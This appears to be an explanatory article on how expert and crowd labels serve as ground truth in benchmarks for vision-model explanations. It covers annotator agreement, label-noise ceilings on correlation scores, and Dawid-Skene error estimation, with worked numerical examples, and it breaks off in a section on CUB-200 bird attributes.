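# Expert labels and crowd labels as ground truth in benchmarks for explaining vision models

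## What these benchmarks test and who supplies the labels

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image and returns an answer about it, such as the species of a bird or the probability that a mole is malignant. It computes the answer in millions of arithmetic steps whose intermediate values have no names. Researchers in explainable AI try to name some of those values or to show which parts of the image the answer depended on. They test these explanations on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of images with a scoring rule. Many of these benchmarks need semantic ground truth, which consists of labels that state which concepts are present in each image and that researchers treat as correct when they score an explanation. A concept, often called an attribute in datasets, is a visual property that a person can name and look for, such as a curved beak. Most of the labels come from people,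 either experts in the subject of the images, such as ornithologists and dermatologists, or non-experts whom researchers recruit online and usually pay by the task.

Suppose a researcher proposes that one unit of a bird classifier, a single internal value that varies from photograph to photograph, detects "striped wing". She runs 1,000 photographs through the model, and 50 of them are labelled as showing a striped wing. The unit takes a high value on 60 photographs, and 40 of those have that label. Her description is correct for 40 of the 60 (a precision of 67%), and the unit detects 40 of the 50 striped wings (a recall of 80%). Both figures depend on the labels. If the labellers overlooked some striped wings, a few of the 20 apparent false alarms may be correct detections, in which case the description should have scored higher.

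### Four kinds of explanation

A saliency map is a heatmap laid over an image, brightest in the regions that had the most influence on the model's output according to the method used. Some methods calculate influence from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Others cover parts of the image and record how the output changes. Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) note in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* that one highlighted region can contain several attributes. If a wing is highlighted, for example, the map does not show whether the stripes, the colour or the shape mattered.

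A unit description is a short phrase, like "striped wing" above, for whatever makes one unit take high values. A person can write it after looking at the photographs that produce the unit's highest values, or a program can pick it from a list by comparing the unit's values with concept labels.

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first predicts named concepts, then uses them to predict the class. The concept predictions are the explanation, and a user can correct one and see how the predicted class changes. Training usually requires concept labels, as testing does, so mistakes in the labels can affect both the model and the test.

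A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once. Single units in the model often respond to several unrelated things, and researchers hope the features will separate them. A feature has no name until somebody proposes one, and that name is then tested in the same way as a description of a unit.

### Matching the labels and describing the model

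The labels describe the photographs and contain no information about the model, which limits what a match with them can prove. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper about language models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished two properties of an explanation that researchers often conflate. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) applies the same definitions to models that handle images and text together.

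An explanation can match an expert's label without being true of the model, and vice versa. If a classifier recognises woodpeckers by the bark they sit on, a heatmap that highlights the wing will look right to an ornithologist and overlap well with her outline of it, but it will misrepresent the model. An accurate heatmap would highlight the bark and score close to zero. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, cites checks by Adebayo and colleagues showing that saliency methods can be insensitive to the model's parameters. A heatmap that barely changes when the parameters change cannot describe what the model computes, however well it fits the expert's outline.

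Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that a test of faithfulness should involve neither human judgement of the explanation's quality nor human-provided gold labels. Such labels reflect what people think the model should do, but an explanation has to work for the model's wrong answers as well as its right ones.

The rule needs qualification for unit descriptions. In the striped-wing test, the labels describe the input rather than the right answer to the model's task, and the test compares them with the unit's actual behaviour. A match is therefore evidence about the model, but only evidence of a correlation. If nearly all the striped wings in the collection belong to woodpeckers, and the woodpeckers sit on bark, then "striped wing", "woodpecker" and "bark" will all score about equally well and cannot be distinguished using labels for stripes alone. A match also does not show that any later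 step of the model uses the unit. A clear failure is more informative if the labels are right, because a unit whose activation stays low on most striped wings is not a detector of striped wings. A failure is less informative for saliency maps, because poor overlap may mean either a bad heatmap or a good heatmap of a model that relied on something outside the outline.

Researchers can test a saliency map without human labels by masking parts of the image. Kibria and Lafond (2026) did this in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, using CUB-200, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. They compared two versions of a model, one that had first learned to write captions and one that had first learned only to classify. In one masking test, they covered the most salient patches first and recorded how fast the model's confidence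 fell. In the other, they covered the least salient patches first, in which case confidence ought to hold up. Separately, they used human annotations to measure how much of the saliency fell on the background and how strongly it was concentrated around 15 marked body parts. The caption-trained version did better on both comparisons with human annotations and on the first masking test, but the other version did slightly better on the second masking test.

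*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* warns that masking results also depend on the size of the patches, what replaces them, and whether the tester tracks confidence in the predicted class or the true one. The 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because nobody can observe the decision process directly and every test is a proxy. This is partly why comparison with human labels remains attractive.

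*There is More to Attention* (2025) argues that plausibility metrics, which measure agreement with people, should take precedence because people read the heatmaps. That is reasonable when the purpose is teaching. The bee-identification system of Mirhaji and colleagues, for example, shows novices what an expert's concepts look like, and its designers state that the rule it displays does not reconstruct the classifier's decision process. Plausibility should not come first, however, when the purpose is auditing a model. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) points out that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may deceive users about why a model behaves as it does. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who reads such an explanation of a prediction about reoffending and takes it for the model's reasoning.

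### Measuring overlap

Researchers usually score a heatmap against a human outline by intersection over union, which is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. The score ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. To get a region from the heatmap, researchers keep only the patches whose saliency exceeds a threshold. If 60 patches remain, an ornithologist's outline of the wing covers 40, and 30 patches are in both, then the two regions together cover 60 + 40 − 30 = 70 patches, and the score is 30/70, or about 0.43.

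This measure has many variants. *SL-CBM* (2026), a paper on concept bottleneck models, adds one that divides the shared area by the area of the heatmap region alone, which gives 30/60 = 0.5 in the example. A tiny region entirely inside the outline scores 1 on this variant but close to 0 on the ordinary measure, so the choice of formula can change how explanations rank even when the labels stay the same.

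The outline an annotator draws matters as much as the scoring formula. *A Multi-Annotator Study of Segmentation Noise and Uncertainty in Turbid Underwater Images* (2026) concludes that where even the most dedicated annotators do not fully agree, scoring against one person's annotation may give a misleading and somewhat arbitrary estimate. The study is small and its annotators were volunteers, but edges are hard to draw in other kinds of images too.

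### One expert, a panel, a crowd

The simplest approach is to treat one expert's judgment as correct. The expert need not see the images, because a dataset can copy a concept label from a field guide to every photograph of a species (a class-level label) instead of having someone label each photograph after looking at it (an image-level label). Information can be lost when expert knowledge is turned into a dataset. For example, a well-known table of mushroom data takes its labels from an Audubon Society field guide, but its compiler put mushrooms of "unknown edibility" in the poisonous class, a sensible precaution for people deciding what to eat. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, observe that the dataset no longer shows which mushrooms those were, and later users have treated the two remaining classes as fact.

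A panel is a group of experts who label the same images, such as radiologists who mark the same scans. Their labels show that radiologists differ from one another and that the same radiologist may give a different answer on a second reading. The organisers then have to settle the differences by vote, by discussion or by handing disputed cases to a senior colleague.

Crowd labelling combines the answers of many non-experts into one label per image. The simplest method is majority vote. A common alternative, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, estimates how often each worker says "striped" when the wing is striped and when it is not. It then uses those estimates to weight the answers, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. *REALM* (2026) notes that both methods require several labels per item. The number of labels varies widely. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised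 Item Response Models* (2026) uses two relabelled versions of one popular image collection, one with about 51 labels per image and the other with about 3. For ImageNet, the collection on which many vision models train, about 49,000 workers from 167 countries checked whether a given concept was present in an image, and the organisers kept images with sufficient agreement.

Some benchmarks combine label sources, and some of these now start with machine-written labels. In *Nereus* (2026), an underwater dataset, a vision-language model writes the annotations. The team scored the test set on a ten-point scale and sent annotations below 8 to domain experts, who arbitrated 63 objects. This saves expert time, but the experts would never have seen an error that scored 8 or higher. Workers who check machine output are also significantly more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to make the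 effort to disagree with it, according to *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers.

### Agreement beyond chance

When two people label the same images, the plain percentage of matching answers flatters them, because some matches would occur even if both answered at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two ornithologists judge 100 photographs for striped wings:

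| | B: striped | B: not striped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: striped** | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| **A: not striped** | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| **Total** | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 15 + 70 = 85 photographs, so observed agreement is 0.85. If A said "striped" to a random 20% and B to a random 25%, they would both say "striped" on 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05 of the photographs and both say "not striped" on 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60, which makes 0.65 by chance. Kappa is the agreement they achieved above chance, divided by the most they could have achieved above chance:

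κ = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and negative values mean agreement worse than chance. The correction for chance lowers the score most when the prevalence of a concept, the share of images that contain it, is low. Suppose the ornithologists agree that one wing is striped and 84 are plain, while A alone marks 7 others as striped and B alone marks 8. They agree on 85 of 100 photographs, but kappa is only about 0.04 because they hardly agree on which wings are striped, which is what the benchmark needs them to identify.

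Computational linguists commonly require a kappa of 0.8, but accept values above 0.67 for some tasks. Researchers use a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, for large crowds in which different people label different items. Both measure agreement, not correctness, so two ornithologists who make the same mistake on the same photograph raise their kappa.

### Is the expert the standard?

The argument for expert labels is that some concepts are visible only to people who have learned to see them, and adding more untrained annotators does not supply the missing knowledge. Högberg and colleagues, who are critical of much else, accept that high-stakes tasks such as spotting a malignant tumour need a high level of expertise. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* also treats expert labels as the standard, using datasets with expert-confirmed labels to test whether its method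 recovers the truth from crowd labels. This kind of test cannot show that a crowd was right and the expert wrong.

In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) dispute the ranking of experts above crowds. They list seven "myths" of human annotation, including that each example has one correct reading, that disagreement is bad and that experts are better. Their evidence comes from medical text. For each sentence, medical experts and 30 crowd workers identified the relation expressed between two highlighted terms. The experts agreed with one another on only 30% of the sentences, and the crowd's most popular answer matched theirs in 95% of those cases. Average accuracy over twelve relations was 0.81 for the crowd and 0.79 for the experts.

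The crowd's lead in that last comparison comes from one vague relation, "associated with", on which the crowd scored 0.87 and the experts 0.31. Without it, the averages are about 0.80 for the crowd and 0.84 for the experts, and the experts were ahead on seven of the twelve relations. The figures support the claim that a large crowd can come close to experts on this task, but they don't show that expertise is worthless.

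Aroyo and Welty's finding about the kind of mistake experts make is more useful for images. Experts were far more likely than the crowd to mark a relation that the sentence did not express, because they knew it to be true. For example, one sentence said only that a physician had identified the relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease, but the experts marked it as stating a cause. An ornithologist might similarly recognise a species and tick "striped wing" because the species has one, even though the wing in the photograph is hidden behind a branch.

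They propose keeping the disagreement. They record the votes on each item as a list of counts, and score an answer by the cosine between that list and a list with all its votes on that answer. An image on which ten workers all choose "striped" scores 1 for "striped". If six choose "striped", three "barred" and one "plain", the score is 6/√(36 + 9 + 1), or 0.88, and the image can count for less in the evaluation. This method needs more labels per image than most datasets have. In their experiments, the pattern of answers stabilized only at about 15 workers per sentence.

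Later evidence on images is mixed. *Looks Can be Deceiving* (2026), on damage assessment from the air, cites work by Blushtein-Livnon and colleagues in which 25 annotators located objects in remote-sensing imagery and a majority vote did better than independent expert review. On another of the seven myths, that detailed guidelines help, *Crowdsourcing of Real-world Image Annotation via Visual Properties* (2026) found that workers agreed most when instructions tied each category to explicit visual properties. This fits Aroyo and Welty's view that guidelines increase agreement without improving quality. But the crowdsourcing paper also reports that image classifiers did better with labels made on these principles, with one rising from 0.593 to 0.732. Those labels came from an earlier experiment, not the crowd study, so they are at most suggestive evidence against Aroyo and Welty's view.

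Högberg and colleagues argue that people who use expert labels tend to treat the expert as an oracle, who always gives the accurate answer, and as a sensor, who registers what is there as neutrally as an instrument. They reject both views, noting that medical observers differ from one another and are inconsistent in their own judgments. In their view, every ground truth results from choices about what to observe, which categories to offer and whom to ask. One of their examples is a model for classifying the surface of Mars, which reached 74% accuracy with 14 terrain types and 92% after the investigators merged them into 5. Which set of categories is right depends on what the map is for. They recommend building several ground truths for the same problem and comparing the results. A benchmark for explanations could do this by scoring each explanation against two sets of labels.

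Observer variation refutes the view of the labeller as an oracle. It is less damaging to the view of the labeller as a sensor, because real instruments vary too. Engineers deal with this by taking repeated readings and estimating an error rate, which here is the probability that a labeller's answer differs from the true state of the image. Munir and colleagues call the statistical version of the sensor view the "noisy sensor" fallacy and say that it mistakes a plurality of views for error. Much of the evidence they discuss concerns matters such as hate speech and street safety, where the label is partly about the annotator's own experience. Whether a scan contains a nodule seems a different sort of question, and whether a wing counts as "striped" may lie somewhere in between.

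In *Would you describe a leopard as yellow?* (2020), Sommerauer, Fokkens and Vossen asked ten crowd workers per statement whether they agreed with statements linking a property to a thing, such as that a rhino can be black. The workers saw no pictures, but a photograph would not settle the question in the title, because people looking at the same leopard can disagree about where yellow ends and brown begins. The three researchers also labelled 154 of the statements themselves. Their agreement, measured by average kappa, rose from 0.51 to 0.72 after they discussed their answers, but they never agreed on 23 statements.

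They then compared the crowd's labels with their own using an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Plain majority vote scored 0.81 in their results table (0.78 in their text). The score rose to 0.88 when they removed answers from workers who contradicted themselves too often, for instance by calling flying both typical of penguins and impossible for them. The remaining workers still agreed poorly, with an alpha of 0.21. A stricter filter that removed every contradictory answer raised alpha to 0.34 but lowered F1 slightly, to 0.85. The test is small, with 131 statements and only 21 positive ones, but it is a clear example of fairly accurate labels despite low agreement.

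Sommerauer and colleagues left the 23 unresolved statements out of the accuracy test because they considered no answer to them incorrect. A benchmark with a single yes-or-no label for every image has only one accepted answer even in disputed cases, such as whether a leopard is yellow, and an explanation that conflicts with that label loses points.

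## How label errors change the score an explanation receives

Labellers sometimes give the wrong answer even when the right one is indisputable. How much these errors lower an explanation's score depends on how frequent they are, how rare the concept is, and whether labellers all make the same mistake. If a worker is right 87% of the time, a perfect explanation of a rare concept can score only about a fifth of the maximum.

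### The ceiling on a perfect explanation

The score used below is Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when a unit's values and the labels rise and fall together exactly and 0 when they have no linear relation. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) supports using it. The paper tested scores by starting with a concept that fitted a unit perfectly, removing some of its positive labels or adding positive labels to random images, and checking whether the score fell. Pearson's correlation fell at least 99% of the time. Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks instead of values, did not pass the test.

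Suppose striped wings appear in a share p of the photographs, and a labeller gives the wrong answer with probability e whether or not the wing is striped. She marks "striped" on most of the striped wings and on a few of the plain ones, so the share of photographs with a positive label is

q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

Now take a perfect explanation, a unit whose value is 1 on every striped wing and 0 everywhere else. The unit and the label are both positive on a share p(1 − e) of the photographs. If they had nothing to do with each other, both would be positive on a share pq. The difference is their covariance:

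p(1 − e) − pq = p(1 − p)(1 − 2e)

Correlation is covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which are √(p(1 − p)) for the unit and √(q(1 − q)) for the labels. The perfect explanation therefore scores

(1 − 2e) × √[ p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)) ]

If half the photographs show striped wings, q is also one half, the square root is 1, and a worker with e = 13% leaves a ceiling of 0.74. (That error rate is realistic. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, measured about 13% among workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks.)

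Label errors lower the ceiling much more when the concept is rare. In 10,000 photographs with only 100 striped wings, the same worker correctly marks 87 of the 100 but also marks 1,287 of the 9,900 plain wings. Only 87 of her 1,374 positive labels are correct, about 6%, and the ceiling drops to 0.21. With symmetric errors, false positives outnumber true ones whenever the error rate e is larger than the concept's frequency p, so this happens at a 2% error rate for a concept found in 1% of images.

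False alarms cause most of this loss. The ceiling is 0.63 if a worker misses 13% of the striped wings and wrongly marks 1% of the plain ones, but 0.25 if those two rates are swapped. (When the rates differ, 1 minus their sum replaces 1 − 2e in the formula.) Instructions that encourage workers to tick a box when in doubt therefore greatly lower the ceiling for rare concepts.

Changing the score does not solve the problem. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) notes that the Matthews coefficient, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables, is not robust when one answer is rare. An alternative is Youden's index, which here is the share of striped wings on which the unit fires minus the share of plain wings on which it does. With correct labels, the index does not depend on how common striped wings are. With the labels of the worker above, the perfect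 unit fires on 87 of the 1,374 wings labeled striped and 13 of the 8,626 labeled plain, so its index is 0.06.

### What voting adds

The usual remedy is a majority vote among several workers. An odd number of voters choosing between two answers always produces a majority, but with more answers there may not be one. *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) gives the example of four workers who answer red, red, blue and yellow. The researcher can drop the item and spend the time on others, pick one of the answers at random, or ask the workers to reconsider. The same paper lists as a key weakness that every vote has the same weight, however good or bad the worker.

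A majority of five is wrong when at least three of the five are wrong. If their errors are independent, meaning that one worker's mistake on a photograph makes another's no more likely once the true answer is fixed, the probability is

10e³(1 − e)² + 5e⁴(1 − e) + e⁵

which is 1.8% for e = 13%. That brings five ordinary workers slightly below an expert who errs 2% of the time.

It is a strong assumption that workers err independently. Suppose all the workers give the same wrong answer on 5% of the photographs, perhaps because a branch casts barred shadows on a plain wing, and each independently mislabels 13% of the rest. The majority is then wrong on 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.018 = 6.7% of photographs.

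| Source of labels | Error rate of final label | Correct share of positive labels, p = 1% | Ceiling, p = 1% | Ceiling, p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 13% | 6% | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Five workers, independent errors | 1.8% | 36% | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| One expert | 2% | 33% | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Five workers, shared mistake on 5% of images | 6.7% | 12% | 0.33 | 0.87 |

More votes help a great deal when workers make independent errors, but hardly at all when they share a mistake. Seven independent workers raise the ceiling for the rare concept to 0.76. *Snorkel* (2017), a paper on combining unreliable labelling rules, cites a bound under which the error of a vote shrinks exponentially as voters are added, provided they are independent and better than chance on average. With the shared mistake, even an unlimited crowd mislabels 5% of the photographs, and the ceiling never passes 0.38. Such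 a crowd can beat the expert in the table only if its members share mistakes on fewer than 2% of the photographs. For rare concepts, the choice between an expert and a crowd depends much more on how often workers share mistakes than on how careless a single worker is.

### When the ranking of explanations survives

Label errors can lower the scores of two methods without changing which one ranks higher. Suppose the errors are unrelated to a unit's values once the true answer is fixed. Then, whatever values the unit takes, its correlation with the labels is its correlation with the truth multiplied by the ceiling. Every unit proposed as a detector of striped wings loses the same proportion of its score, so the order stays the same. But the gap between scores shrinks. With one worker's labels at 1% prevalence, true scores of 0.8 and 0.6 become 0.17 and 0.13, and chance could easily reverse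 their order in a small sample of photographs.

When methods name different concepts, label errors no longer reduce every score by the same factor. Suppose half the images in a collection show birds and 1% show striped wings. One method describes a unit as "striped wing", with a true correlation of 0.6, and another describes it as "bird", with a true correlation of 0.3. One worker's labels reduce the scores to 0.13 for "striped wing" and 0.22 for "bird", so the worse description scores higher. Five independent votes restore the correct order, with scores of 0.35 and 0.29. If the five voters share the same mistake, the scores are 0.20 and 0.26, and the order is wrong again. A benchmark with noisy labels therefore favours methods that give vague, common descriptions over specific ones.

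F1 passed the same spoiled-label tests as correlation, but it can rank a useless unit above a perfect one when label errors are independent. Against the single worker's labels at 1% prevalence, the perfect striped-wing unit has an F1 of 0.12. A unit that fires on every photograph gets 0.24, because all 1,287 of the worker's false alarms count as correct detections. Intersection over union has the same fault, since it always ranks yes-or-no detectors in the same order as F1. Balanced error, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, does better. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) cites a proof by Menon and colleagues that, among measures built only from those two rates, balanced error is the only one whose best classifier is always the same under wrong labels as under right ones.

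The most serious failure occurs when the labellers' mistakes follow the same cues as the model. In the earlier example of 10,000 photographs with 100 striped wings, the workers might mark those 100 correctly but also mark 500 plain wings that have barred shadows on them. Unit A fires only on the 100 striped wings, while unit B fires on all 600 photographs with stripes or barred shadows. Unit A's true correlation with striped wings is 1 and unit B's is 0.40, but measuring against the workers' labels reverses the two scores.

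Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, worked out the corresponding algebra for a medical test scored against an imperfect reference test. If the errors of the two tests are independent, a useful test can only look worse than it is, or at best as good. If they are dependent, each measured accuracy gains an extra term. In the notation used here, the covariance between a unit and the labels becomes

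(1 − 2e) × cov(unit, truth) + p·k₁ + (1 − p)·k₀

where k₁ is the covariance between unit and label among striped wings alone, and k₀ is the same among plain wings. When the unit and the labellers fall for the same shadows, k₀ is positive, and it can outweigh everything the first term loses.

One way to correct label errors is to recheck only the photographs on which the unit and the labels disagree, a method medical researchers call discrepant analysis. Critics cited by Subtil and colleagues consider it inherently biased because it usually overestimates accuracy, and the US Food and Drug Administration calls it inappropriate, but Subtil and colleagues found it preferable in some scenarios. In the shadow example, rechecking would correct the labels that lowered unit A's score and raise that score to 1. Unit B would keep its score of 1 because it never disagrees with the workers' labels.

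Results on how often rankings change in practice are fairly reassuring for classifiers. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that at least 3.3% of test labels are wrong on average across ten datasets. In the two image collections it examines closely, correcting the labels did not change the relative ranking of models. On the originally mislabelled images, though, higher-capacity models did worse than lower-capacity ones against the corrected labels, and had reproduced the wrong labels more often. This is the same pattern as in unit B, but it affected too few images to change the overall ranking.

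Oikarinen and colleagues report that, for unit descriptions, correlations fell when crowd labels replaced an image-and-text model's judgments, but the order of five description methods remained stable. The order was identical for one of the two vision models they examined. For the other, one method rose from fourth to second when only crowd labels were used, although its lead over the next method was smaller than the standard error.

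Outlines give more cause for concern. Lampert, Stumpf and Gançarski (2013), in *An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation*, compared detectors on natural scenes, fissures in aerial photographs, landslides in satellite images and blood vessels in medical images. They built several ground truths from the same annotators, such as everything that anyone had marked, or only what half or three quarters had marked. The ranking of the detectors depended heavily on which ground truth was used. Voting also made the detectors look better than they were, because it favours obvious features. Annotators and detectors both have trouble with low contrast, so voting can leave out the same faint fissures that a detector misses, and the detector is not penalised for missing them.

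### Estimating each worker's errors

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents an alternative to majority voting, designed for patient records whose true answers are unknown. In its example, five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale.

Their model uses the prevalence of each true answer and a confusion matrix for each worker, a table that gives the probability of each answer she might choose for each possible truth. For a yes-or-no concept, the matrix requires two numbers, her miss rate and her false alarm rate. For the anaesthetists' four-point scale, it requires twelve. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) notes that the full model often overfits small datasets, and describes a simpler version with a single error rate per worker.

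*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) used chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three radiologists independently judged whether each man's pleura, the membrane around the lungs, had thickened.

The procedure starts with a guess at the true labels, and a majority vote is good enough for this. At least two radiologists reported thickening in 76 men (4.5%).

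The next step is to estimate each reader's confusion matrix, treating the guess as if it were the truth. Reader 1 missed 11 of the 76 men (14%), reader 2 missed 19 (25%) and reader 3 missed 12 (16%). Among the other 1,616, the readers raised 23, 59 and 21 false alarms (1.4%, 3.7% and 1.3%).

These rates then give a better estimate of the true labels. Let A be the probability of the three answers for one man if he has thickening, found by multiplying the three readers' individual probabilities, and let B be the same product if he does not. Bayes' rule gives the probability of thickening as

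pA / (pA + (1 − p)B)

This comes to about 11% for a man whom only reader 1 flagged and 2% for a man whom only reader 2 flagged, because reader 2 raises more false alarms. A majority vote treats both men the same.

The next step recalculates the confusion matrices using the new probabilities in place of the first guess, so a case with an 11% probability counts as 0.11 of a positive. Repeating the two steps moves the estimates towards the values that make the recorded answers most probable. Dawid and Skene call the procedure slow but sure. Walter and Irwig's final estimates for the miners are a prevalence of 5.4% and miss rates of 24%, 36% and 25%. With these estimates, a miner flagged only by reader 1 has a 27% chance of having thickening, and one flagged only by reader 2 has a 6% chance.

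The method can also choose the label that only a minority of workers gave. Suppose two careful workers are right 95% of the time, three careless ones are right 60% of the time, and half of all wings are striped. If the two careful workers say "striped" and the other three disagree, the odds in favour of stripes are (0.95/0.05)² × (0.4/0.6)³, or about 107 to 1.

In simulations, Dawid–Skene can be substantially more accurate than majority voting. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators, two of whom were adversarial. With five answers per item, majority voting was correct 87.3% of the time and Dawid–Skene 94.4%. The advantage shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 points when mediocre annotators replaced the adversarial pair. It grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when errors depended on the true class, because majority voting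 cannot correct for such errors. However, the simulated annotators made their errors independently, which matches the assumption behind Dawid–Skene.

Disagreement among real annotators sometimes fits the method's assumptions. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) analysed a language dataset and found that individual annotators' stable habits explained more of the disagreement than item difficulty did. Confusion matrices are meant to capture such habits.

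### Mistakes that leave no disagreement

According to *Snorkel*, Dawid and Skene assume that workers err independently given the truth, and that a worker's accuracy may depend on the true class but not on the particular item. Barred shadows violate both assumptions, because workers who are accurate on plain wings in general are all inaccurate on the same group of them.

The estimates can then mislead, as the X-ray example shows. Reader 2 appears to be the worst of the three, but Walter and Irwig point out that he may use different criteria, and that the data are also consistent with correlated errors between readers 1 and 3. If those two trained together and both overlook faint thickening, some of the 59 men whom only reader 2 flagged would be real cases. Reader 2 would then be the most sensitive of the three, but these correct detections would lower his estimated accuracy. Data from three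 readers can't be used to check this, because they provide seven independent counts and the model has seven unknowns.

With a fourth reader, there are more counts than are needed to estimate the model, so researchers can test whether it fits. Walter and Irwig caution that the test may have low power and that a poor fit can have other causes. The test also misses some shared mistakes. If workers respond to a barred shadow exactly as they respond to a real stripe, their answers fit the Dawid–Skene model perfectly, but with "looks striped" as the hidden truth. The procedure then estimates that quantity very well, and the answers give no sign that the researcher wanted a different one.

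A related model, GLAD, adds a difficulty for each item. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives GLAD's formula for the probability of a correct answer as 1/(1 + exp(−αβ)), where α is the annotator's ability and β is how easy the item is. A negative β would describe a photograph that fools able workers. But the probability of each vote is the same for a plain wing with β = −2 as for a striped wing with β = 2, so one cannot tell from the votes whether a photograph is deceptive or easy.

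The basic model has the same ambiguity on a larger scale, because reversing every true label and every worker's reliability leaves the answers equally probable. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) notes that researchers therefore typically assume workers are at least as good as chance, individually or on average. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, build a mild form of this assumption into their software, which starts with a weak expectation that raters are right 60% of the time. The assumption is sensible for workers across a whole collection, but it is false for the photographs with shadows.

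Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove a general version of the point. They write about language models as labellers, but the argument applies to any group of labellers. If errors may depend on one another in any way, the answers place no limit on the prevalence of the concept, because the answers could always be unrelated to the truth. For the miners, every prevalence from 0% to 100% would be compatible with the radiologists' reports. This holds even if we assume that true positives receive at least as many "yes" answers as true negatives.

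Outside information about the labels' accuracy helps. Suppose the majority labels 7.6% of wings as striped, as in the table's shared-mistake case, and an independent check on a sample shows that the majority is right on at least 93% of striped wings and at least 93% of plain ones. The bounds of Chen and colleagues then place the true prevalence between 0.6% and 8.1%. This range is wide but contains the true value, 1%, whereas a researcher who trusted the vote would have reported 7.6%. Chen and colleagues also recommend recording who gave which answer. In their test with three language models that labelled toxic text, this roughly halved the width of the range compared with using only the number of votes.

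The sample has to include items on which everyone agreed. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), which describes a scheme for labeling historical documents, accepts a label when two separate systems of models and human juries agree on it, and sends only conflicts to an expert. It bounds the final error rate by multiplying the error rates of the two systems. If each system is wrong on 5% of items and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25%. But if they are wrong on the same 5%, the rate stays at 5%, and the expert never sees those items.

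A program that uses the image as well as the votes can sometimes correct a unanimous mistake. *Learning Supervised Topic Models for Classification and Regression from Crowds* (2018) reports a case in which all three annotators mislabelled a photograph as "inside city" and the model still inferred the correct class. Oikarinen and colleagues similarly use an image model's guess as the starting probability in Bayes' rule. This extra evidence is valuable, but it comes from another vision model, which will confirm the mistake if it responds to barred shadows in the same way as the model being examined.

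### A lone expert

A single expert's labels are also not enough to estimate her error rates. Walter and Irwig count three unknowns, the prevalence, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, but only one independent figure in the data, the share of positive labels. Suppose an ornithologist marks 296 of 10,000 photographs as showing striped wings. She would produce the same count if 296 photographs showed striped wings and she made no mistakes, or if 100 did and she had an error rate of 2%, finding 98 of them and raising 198 false alarms. She would also produce it if none did and her false-alarm rate was about 3%.

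Asking an expert to label the same photographs again would expose her slips, but not a bias, because she would repeat it. If she labels stripes from her knowledge of the species rather than from what the photograph shows, a unit that recognises the species will score better than one that detects visible stripes. Lampert and colleagues observe that relying on one annotator lets an algorithm learn that annotator's bias. A concept bottleneck model trained and tested on one expert's labels then scores higher when it copies her mistakes.

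Treating an expert as infallible also inflates the estimated error rates of other labellers. Walter and Irwig warn of this effect when people are tempted to assume that a senior clinician is always right, at least compared with junior students. The effect is surprisingly large for a rare concept. Suppose the ornithologist has the 2% error rate above and a crowd labels all 10,000 photographs perfectly. The crowd marks only 98 of her 296 "striped" wings as striped, so it appears to have missed two thirds of them.

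## Bird attributes from single crowd workers

The bird dataset CUB-200-2011 is the usual test for concept bottleneck models, and its concept labels come from people with no training in birds. It lists 312 attributes, each a combination of part, property and value, such as "wing colour: brown". For each of the 11,788 photographs, one Mechanical Turk worker marked every attribute as present or absent and rated their certainty from 1 (not visible) to 4 (definite). This produced about 3.7 million yes-or-no labels. Because no two workers judged the same photograph, researchers cannot calculate a kappa between workers or estimate a worker's error rate with the Dawid–Skene method.

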